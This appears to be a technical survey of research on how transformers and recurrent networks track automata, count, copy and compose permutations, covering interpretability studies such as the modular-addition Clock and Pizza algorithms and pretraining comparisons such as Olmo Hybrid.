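A transformer with a few layers cannot update a state 100 times in a row. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* explains how it can still track an automaton. Each input symbol defines a function that gives the next state for every current state. Each layer combines neighbouring functions in pairs, as an NC1 circuit does with the moves of a group, so after seven layers each position has the combined function of up to 128 symbols. Applying that function to the start state gives the current state. The number of layers therefore only has to grow as $\log T$ to track any finite automaton for $T$ steps.

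If the automaton contains only solvable groups, a constant number of layers is enough. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that such an automaton breaks down into counters modulo a fixed number and memory cells that an input can overwrite. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part. For a counter, attention adds up the inputs and the feedforward network looks up the remainder. The lookup needs more units for longer strings, so this does not contradict the proof that a single layer of fixed size cannot compute parity.

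The paper calls any solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the string's length. This includes exact solutions, although "shortcut" usually implies a method that fails on some inputs.

The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols and asking for the state after every symbol. For each automaton, the best run at some depth got over 99% of positions right on new strings. The networks could not have memorized the answers, since there are more than $10^{30}$ possible strings. Typical runs were often much worse than the best:

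| Task | Layers | Best of 20 runs | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk along nine places with a wall at each end | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 2 | 99.8 | 83.0 |
| Even permutations of five objects ($A_5$) | 7 | 100 | 77.2 |
| Even permutations of four objects ($A_4$) | 10 | 99.1 | 74.1 |
| All permutations of five objects ($S_5$) | 13 | 99.3 | 91.2 |

*Scores are percentages of positions.*

The networks needed more layers for $A_4$ than for $A_5$, although $A_4$ is solvable and $A_5$ is not. The researchers suggest that the answers for $A_5$, the larger group, may carry more information to learn from.

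On the walk, some attention heads matched a two-layer solution that the paper had derived in theory. The first layer adds up the moves, and the second finds the last time the walker was at a wall. The moves since then determine the current position, so the network can ignore everything earlier.

### What happened when the share of ones changed

In a further test, the researchers trained transformers to compute the parity of 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. They then changed only the share of ones. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from half, while an LSTM stayed perfect at every share from 5% to 95%.

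A network that counts the ones and looks up the answer would fail in this way. Fewer than one random 40-bit string in a million has five ones or fewer, so the network hardly ever sees such a total at the end of a string in training. When the researchers sorted the test strings by their number of ones, accuracy was lower for totals that were rare in training. The networks made more errors on low totals than on high ones. Low totals occur mostly near the start of a string in training, and the networks may have learned to associate them with those positions. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low totals.

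A scratchpad also fixed the problem, but only when the researchers combined it with an attention bias towards recent symbols. Without that bias, the scratchpad did not improve results on longer strings. The network can still use the parallel method instead of the states it has written.

Combining functions in pairs is a legitimate parallel algorithm that takes about $\log T$ steps, where a recurrent network takes $T$. The paper treats such shortcuts as valid and attributes the errors to shortcuts that a network has only partly learned. A network that computes parity by counting ones must handle 41 possible totals on strings of 40 bits and 501 on strings of 500, whereas one that flips a bit has only two states. Training includes many examples of both states but almost none of the extreme totals. The counting network has therefore learned a sound method for the totals it has seen, but its accuracy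 on them is poor evidence that it can compute parity in general.

### Rare errors in a one-bit memory

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tests models on a flip-flop, a memory cell that can be overwritten. It uses strings such as "w 0 i 1 i 0 r", where w writes the next bit to memory, i means that the next bit should be ignored, and r marks where the model must output the stored bit, here 0. A two-layer transformer can represent the solution. The task is essentially the two-state one that has no C-RASP program.

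Liu and colleagues' standard transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters. It trained on strings of 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read". On new strings of the same kind, properly trained transformers made no errors in 26,508 reads. Liu and colleagues then tested them on strings with 98% "ignore" instructions and on strings with only 10%, using over 340,000 reads for each. Most of the transformers made occasional errors, at rates that varied widely between seeds and within a single training run. A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters and a twentieth of the training steps made no errors in any of 100 runs.

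The perfect first score mostly reflected common cases. In the training mix, at most about 3 reads in 100,000 come more than 100 instructions after the latest write. A network that guessed on all of those would still have at least a 70% chance of getting all 26,508 reads right. When 98% of instructions are "ignore", more than a third of the reads late in a string are that far from the latest write. The transformers also made errors on strings full of recent writes, so distance does not explain all of their errors.

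Liu and colleagues count any accuracy below 100% as a failure, because a larger computation may depend on many such lookups. If one lookup in 10,000 goes wrong, a computation that needs 1,000 of them fails nearly 10% of the time.

They trained 10,625 transformers to find a remedy. Heavy dropout and penalties on spread-out attention reduced some error rates by orders of magnitude but did not reliably eliminate the errors. Sharper attention was sometimes concentrated on the wrong write instruction. Including the rare kinds of strings in training worked best, and 6 of 25 runs then showed no errors.

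Attention weights did not reliably show what the networks were doing. Some networks gave the most weight to an irrelevant symbol and still answered correctly, because later parts of a network can discard what attention brings in. To identify a computation, researchers therefore have to change parts of the network and see how its answers change.

### Addition modulo a prime, taken apart

The best-known example of this approach is adding two numbers modulo a prime. The input always has the same length, so the task tests what a network learns rather than what it can compute as strings grow. With a modulus of 113, there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so a large enough network could store all the answers in a table.

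Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these inputs. It soon got all the training sums right, but it did poorly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The final network worked as follows:

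1. It turns each number $a$ into a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. It does this for several whole numbers $k$, called frequencies.
2. Attention and the feedforward network combine the two points by a rule from trigonometry, $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$, and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.
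4. It adds up these scores over all the frequencies.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Using only one would leave little margin for error. For example, frequency 14 gives 1 to the right answer and 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8. But frequency 35 gives that wrong answer −0.99, and with equal weights its total over all five is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

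Several kinds of evidence support this account. The learned vectors for the numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies, and a sum of the predicted cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The most direct evidence came from interventions on the feedforward network's activations. If the account is right, only ten directions in those activations matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed those ten, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. Removing everything except those ten halved the original loss.

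They also applied such tests throughout training. The trigonometric method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the loss on unseen sums stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorized answers. A tester who looked only at test accuracy at 9,000 passes would have concluded that the network had merely memorized its data.

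### The dispute over which algorithm networks learn

Similar networks can reach the same accuracy in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the Clock, because it adds angles as a clock adds hours. In their second method, the Pizza, the network averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in. Its score for an answer $c$ is

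$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of the circle, since their midpoint is then near the centre. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left such a network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got 100%.

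Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the Pizza. Many networks used neither. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the others used lines or more complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each frequency still sorts the numbers into rough groups. On the circle for frequency 14, for instance, numbers that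 differ by 8 are neighbours, and each neuron responds to one stretch of neighbours. Several frequencies together identify the answer, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of learned circuits in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and concluded that uniform and trainable attention lead to the same algorithm, with geometrically equivalent representations. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, classifying its networks with a measure from Zhong and colleagues that tracks how much the score of the right answer depends on $a-b$. It also warns against relying on how well a formula fits, because the Clock's cosines explain 81% of the variation even in outputs generated from the Pizza formula.

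Part of the dispute is about how much detail two computations must share to count as the same algorithm. The distinction is useful even if both methods fit one template, because the Pizza formula correctly predicted which sums would fail after the other circles were removed.

### Extracting an automaton

When the task is to simulate a finite automaton, a tester can try to recover the automaton the network has learned. The usual starting point is the L* algorithm. One of its two kinds of query is whether the network accepts a given string, which the tester can answer by running the network. L* treats two beginnings of a string as the same state until it finds an ending for which the network accepts one of the resulting strings and rejects the other. For parity, 1 and 111 share a state because they get the same answer whatever follows, but 1 and 11 belong to different states.

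The second question is whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string, which is generally infeasible to check. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav developed a method for RNNs that approximates the answer. It divides the network's hidden states into regions, treats the regions as the states of a second automaton, and compares the two automata. If they disagree, either the proposed automaton does not match the network, and L* receives a counterexample, or the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one.

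*Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapted this method to one-layer transformers, using the final vector at each position as the hidden state. One experiment trained transformers on only valid strings to predict which symbols could come next. On simple languages, such as strings of only ones, the networks seemed to generalize well to longer valid strings. On random strings, they did worse than a baseline that allowed every symbol, or barely better, a failure that testing only on valid strings had hidden. In other cases, saturated attention made the network misidentify the symbols that determine the state.

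Extraction has limits too. An LSTM with a leaking counter, for example, may not match any small automaton. If the search reaches its time limit, it may return a simple automaton that matches the network only on short strings.

### Permutations and counts inside language models

Researchers have also begun to apply interventions to language models. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes two ways these models compose permutations. One combines neighbouring moves in a hierarchy, much like the seven-layer method above. The other first computes whether the combined permutation is odd or even, which takes a constant number of layers, and then combines moves to get the rest of the answer.

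The two methods give different results under activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the network then gives the first input's answer. With the second method, patching at some positions and layers restores that answer only if the two inputs' permutations are both odd or both even. About half of random pairs meet this condition, so restoration at those positions and layers averages 50%. At other positions and layers it is 100%.

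A simpler technique is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity from the network's internal states. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked six open-weight models to count repeated items. Their probe recovered the exact count from the early layers 69% to 96% of the time. But changing the readable quantity at the last input token had almost no effect on the answers. Changing it across the items themselves, about halfway through the layers, affected the answers in three of the six models.

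### Checks to run, in order

1. **Change the distribution.** Keep the training length and vary how often each symbol occurs. Plot accuracy against any quantity the network might be using in place of the state, such as the number of ones.
2. **Test rare cases.** Generate strings on which a suspected shortcut would fail, and include invalid strings if the task has them. Report the number of errors and the number of trials for several seeds and several points in training.
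3. **Intervene on internal states.** Write down what each suspected algorithm predicts before making the edit, and compare the result with that of random edits. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, for instance, removed randomly chosen frequencies as a control, averaging over 20 draws for each network.
4. **Extract an automaton if the task has finitely many states.** Compare it with the correct automaton, then run the network on strings where the two differ. If the network gives the right answer on such a string, the error was in the extraction.

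## From small trained networks to large language models

A proof about all transformers of fixed depth applies to both a two-layer transformer and an eighty-layer transformer language model. Training results don't carry over as easily, because the small network learns one task from random starting weights, while the large model has already trained on trillions of tokens of text, some of which may have taught it the task or a similar one. Evidence is mixed on whether the small network's score predicts anything about the large model.

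### Choosing architectures with small tasks

Designers use small tasks because pretraining is expensive. In describing where the Tasklets tasks come from, Zuhri and colleagues say that Arora and colleagues introduced multi-query recall in 2023 to compare attention with gated convolutions. The task is relevant to real text because, according to *Olmo Hybrid*, Arora and colleagues attributed most of the gap in loss between linear RNNs and transformers to recall. For example, if an article mentions an unusual name twice, a model that can look up the first mention predicts the second better.

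In 2024, Poli and colleagues assembled a wider suite of tasks, which included recall with distractors between the key-value pairs, recall with keys of several tokens, copying that skips filler symbols, and memorizing a fixed dictionary. They used such tasks to guide the design of hybrid architectures, which combine different kinds of layer. If an architecture's scores on a suite correlate with its quality as a language model, designers can discard weak designs early. However, they cannot tell from the correlation which ability matters, because architectures differ in many ways at once.

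Recent designs are still tested on similar tasks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, tested their linear layer on reversing strings and operating several stacks. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) uses both tasks and adds multi-query recall at up to eight times the training length and a search for one pair among thousands of distractors. None of these four tasks is a running sum or a permutation task, which are the relevant tests for the complex multipliers of Mamba-3 (2026). The trained Mamba-3 networks of Chung and colleagues fell well short of what such multipliers allow.

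*Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) avoids some of the usual tuning problems by picking one learning rate per architecture using five seeds, then training the final networks with ten new seeds. With 128 associations to remember, the transformer averaged 99.4%, the paper's new recurrent design 90.3% and Mamba-2 48.5%.

Theory suggests that the transformer's lead depends on how the query identifies the item. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) prove that when the network must find an item by its content, a class of state-space models needs exponentially more width than attention to perform equally well. When the item is identified by its position, the state-space model needs less memory.

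### A pretraining comparison that tested an expressivity prediction

*Olmo Hybrid* extends work on small tasks to full pretraining. Transformers recall well but, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ, cannot track permutations of five objects at every sequence length. A Gated DeltaNet with negative multipliers can track these permutations but recalls less well. A hybrid that alternates the two kinds of layer should be able to do both.

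A hybrid should also manage a task that each of the architectures it combines fails at alone. Five variables hold positions in a long string of bits, a program swaps the variables many times, and the network must then give the bit that one of them points to. The researchers prove that a hybrid can do this at every length. When they trained small networks on code-like versions of the three tasks, the hybrid was close to perfect on all of them.

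They then pretrained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test with inputs of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0% and Olmo 3 scored 70.9%. Part of that lead came from removing the position encoding late in training. When both models used the same method for long inputs, the hybrid scored 76.9%.

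The researchers also trained smaller models of seven sizes and fitted a formula in which the loss falls with the number of training tokens $D$ as $B/D^{0.22}$. The coefficient $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With all else equal, the hybrid would need about

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

times fewer tokens to reduce this part of the loss to the same level. The difference in $B$ was statistically clear only when the researchers fixed the exponents to be the same for every architecture.

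So the more expressive architecture did better, as predicted. But a further comparison undermines the explanation. The researchers removed the negative multipliers, which the small networks had needed for state tracking, and repeated the language-model training:

| Architecture | State tracking, 128 updates | Recall from 128 bits | Bits per byte at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | poor | near 100% | 0.682 |
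| Gated DeltaNet, negative multipliers | near 100% | 68% | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet, non-negative only | 22% | 67% | 0.674 |
| Hybrid, negative multipliers | near 100% | 100% | 0.669 |
| Hybrid, non-negative only | 36% | 100% | 0.667 |

*Guessing scores 20% on state tracking and 50% on recall. Bits per byte measures how well the separately trained language models predict mathematics, code and answers to questions. Lower is better.*

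State tracking collapsed without negative multipliers, but language modelling was no worse. Recall doesn't predict language-modelling performance either. The pure Gated DeltaNet recalled less than the transformer but had lower bits per byte at all seven sizes, although the models' parameter counts were not exactly equal.

The researchers acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, which treats language as a huge collection of separate skills, each rarer than the last. If an architecture cannot represent a skill, it must approximate it with a large lookup table, which takes more data. This could explain why extra expressivity would lower the loss on ordinary text, but the theory gives no way to tell which skills that text contains. Long chains of swaps may be very rare in it. A Gated DeltaNet without negative multipliers may also still be able to do some things a transformer can't.

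Other results favor hybrids but don't support the explanation that they do better because they are more expressive. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, hybrids with 350 million parameters generally had a lower loss than pure stacks of the same size. Switching the optimizer from AdamW to Muon also lowered the loss in every matched comparison, even though the optimizer doesn't affect an architecture's expressivity.

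Rounding errors, a familiar problem in small linear RNNs, may also affect large models. After further training as an assistant, the Olmo hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless the researchers turned off a software optimization that slightly alters rounding. Storing the recurrent state in 32-bit numbers restored the scores to a similar level. The researchers suspect that rounding errors build up over the recurrent updates.

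### How often a task appears in the training data

A large model learns many tasks from one corpus, so it may fail at a task only because examples were scarce. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues showed in June 2026 that testing for this by comparing corpora in which the task is more or less common can give even the direction of the effect wrong.

They generated hundreds of random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, and trained LSTMs and transformers to predict strings from them. Each symbol or state counted as a task, and the researchers measured prediction error only where that symbol or state was involved. They built the training data in two ways:

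- **Correlational:** Draw strings freely from each automaton and record how often the target happens to occur.
- **Causal:** Fix the total number of occurrences in advance. The program first divides this total among the strings. It then builds each string much as FLaRe's sampler does, but aims for a set number of occurrences instead of a set length.

When the number of occurrences of a symbol was set directly, the error on that symbol fell as the number increased. With free sampling, the error rose up to about 250 occurrences and then fell. Automata that rarely produce a given symbol tend to be easier to learn for other reasons, so the corpora with few occurrences came mostly from easy automata. Setting the number removes this confound because every automaton then generates corpora with few occurrences and corpora with many.

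The same danger exists in studies that relate a language model's skills to their frequency in its training text, and it is harder to remove there. A program can count every use of an automaton's state exactly, but someone has to decide what counts as an example of translation or arithmetic in ordinary text. The size of the effect in these experiments is also weak evidence about large models, since the researchers trained each architecture at one size and without tuning.

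### What pretraining changes in copying and retrieval

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), from Hahn's group, tested whether pretraining removes the limits on length generalization that C-RASP predicts. In the retrieval tasks, the model sees a string and a query symbol, and must return the symbol just before or after the query in the string. In the copying tasks, it must write out the string forwards or backwards.

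C-RASP programs exist for retrieval when the query symbol occurs once or when the model must use its first occurrence, and for copying strings without repeated symbols. No C-RASP program exists for retrieval from the *last* occurrence, which is essentially the flip-flop task, or for copying strings with repeated symbols. These results hold in both directions.

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 70 billion parameters did not follow this pattern when they learned the tasks from examples in a prompt. On strings of up to 50 symbols, they were consistently better at returning the symbol after the query than the one before it. They copied strings with repeats almost perfectly but did poorly on retrieval from the first occurrence, even though a program exists only for the retrieval task.

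After fine-tuning, the results again matched the theory. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task at lengths up to 100 and tested it on lengths from 101 to 200. It was perfect on every task that has a C-RASP program and made errors on the four that have none. The difference between the two directions largely disappeared.

That difference came from two kinds of attention heads. Induction heads retrieve the symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and other heads retrieve the symbol that preceded it. Removing the induction heads ruined forward copying but left backward copying almost untouched, and removing the other heads had the opposite effect. Pretraining had strengthened the induction heads more, probably because continuing a repeated phrase is more useful in ordinary text than reversing one.

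The near-perfect copying at 50 symbols did not hold at greater lengths either. The models made small errors when copying paragraphs of shuffled pseudo-Latin about 500 tokens long. These errors almost always began at a token that also appeared elsewhere in the paragraph with a different continuation. The models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, perhaps because the meaning helped them track their position in the text. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) reported a similar failure in pretrained models fine-tuned to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that differed from model to model, then dropped abruptly.

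Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining cannot overcome the architecture's limits. Their fine-tuning evidence comes from one model with one kind of position encoding, and the encoding matters a lot for copying. Jelassi and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch with an encoding that restricts some heads to nearby tokens. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, it copied strings of up to 1,000 almost perfectly. The limit therefore depends on the combination of architecture, encoding and training, and pretraining alone did not remove it.

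Larger models did no better on permutations. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models on sequences of up to 16 rearrangements of five objects, then asked them where one object was after 256 rearrangements. The models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters averaged 22%, 21% and 18% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Counting and tracking in current models

Dai and Fan asked 205 language models to count identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas. They define a model's counting capacity as the number of items up to which it gives the exact count more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Between the oldest and newest groups of models, the median capacity grew 1.6-fold while the context window grew about 80-fold.

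Accuracy fell abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity. Some wrong answers were off by exactly 100, as if the model had lost only one digit of the total.

They also tested how well models could follow four objects through a series of swaps. With written reasoning turned off, models with a higher counting capacity could generally follow more swaps, with a rank correlation of 0.66 across 22 models. Most of this correlation came from differences between companies, and it fell to 0.31 without the five Anthropic models.

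An intervention suggests that models store their state in a similar way for the two tasks. In three open-weight models, Dai and Fan replaced the internal states at the last eight to twelve items with those from a sequence of a different length, then let the model read more items. The model often continued from the other sequence's count, and did so exactly in 10 of 13 tests on gpt-oss-20b and 7 of 18 on gpt-oss-120b. In Gemma 4 26B, the same kind of edit to a history of swaps moved 28% to 59% of answers towards the other history's arrangement, compared with 13% to 39% for a sham edit. When Gemma could reason in writing before answering, it reread the swaps and reversed the edit's effect in 38 of 39 cases.

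Counting capacity correlated only weakly with some well-known benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many fields), at 0.24, and SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), at 0.31. It correlated more strongly with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. After Dai and Fan controlled for general ability, that correlation was 0.74 across 24 models. They found it by searching through 66 benchmarks, though it held up after a correction for this search. It is uncertain whether counting capacity helps predict a new model's time horizon, since the true improvement in prediction could easily be zero.

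### Tokenization, missing steps and architecture

When a language model miscounts, people often blame tokenization. A model that receives a word as one token doesn't get the letters as separate inputs, so it may miscount them even if it can count tokens. Testers can reduce this problem by separating the items with delimiters, as Dai and Fan did, or with spaces, as Veitsman and colleagues did.

The encoding still matters after that. One model counted a's up to 89 when commas separated them but only up to 19 with section signs. But across 16 models and 11 encodings, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the encoding for 6%. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, the shares were 39% and 30%. The encoding can therefore change which of two similar models counts higher, but it doesn't explain why every model eventually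 miscounts.

Running the same model with written reasoning on and off tests for missing intermediate steps. Reasoning increased the number of swaps the model could follow in 12 of 13 models, with a median increase of 4.6-fold. Across 77 models, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

Dai and Fan attribute the difference to what the model can write down. After each swap, it can write the new arrangement and which swap comes next. After the 40th of 200 identical a's, it can write "40", but nothing in the text marks which *a* that was. This is an extreme form of the problem with copying repeated text, because every *a* looks like the right place to continue from.

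The role of architecture is harder to isolate in commercial models because they also differ in data, size and training. Isolating it requires a comparison like the one in *Olmo Hybrid*, where a small transformer and a small Gated DeltaNet learned from the same kind of code and only the Gated DeltaNet kept track of long series of updates. If a model still fails after the encoding is changed and written steps are added, the cause may be its training rather than its architecture.

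### Why a bound on one pass does not bound the whole model

The TC0 bound applies to a single forward pass, in which the model reads its input once and produces one token. A scratchpad adds a pass for every token written, so the bound no longer applies to the final answer.

The bound still limits what the model can do in each pass. A model that writes a fixed number of steps also stays within the bound, because a fixed number of constant-depth circuits in a row is still a constant-depth circuit. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer composing a series of five-object permutations must therefore write more steps as the series grows. Each step, including finding the right place in the input, must also be simple enough for one pass.

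A model that can use a scratchpad may not learn to use it at every length. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to write out the full arrangement after every swap. It was perfect at the training lengths, up to 32 swaps, but at 256 swaps it got 0.8% of final arrangements right, the same as guessing.

A model can avoid the long calculation by calling a program, since a one-line script can count a million items. But if the model has to type the items into the script, it must copy them correctly. Dai and Fan had two models copy a row of identical items into a tool call, and both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items, so the script would count the wrong string. Veitsman and colleagues suggest letting a tool do the copying as well, so that the text never has to pass through the model.
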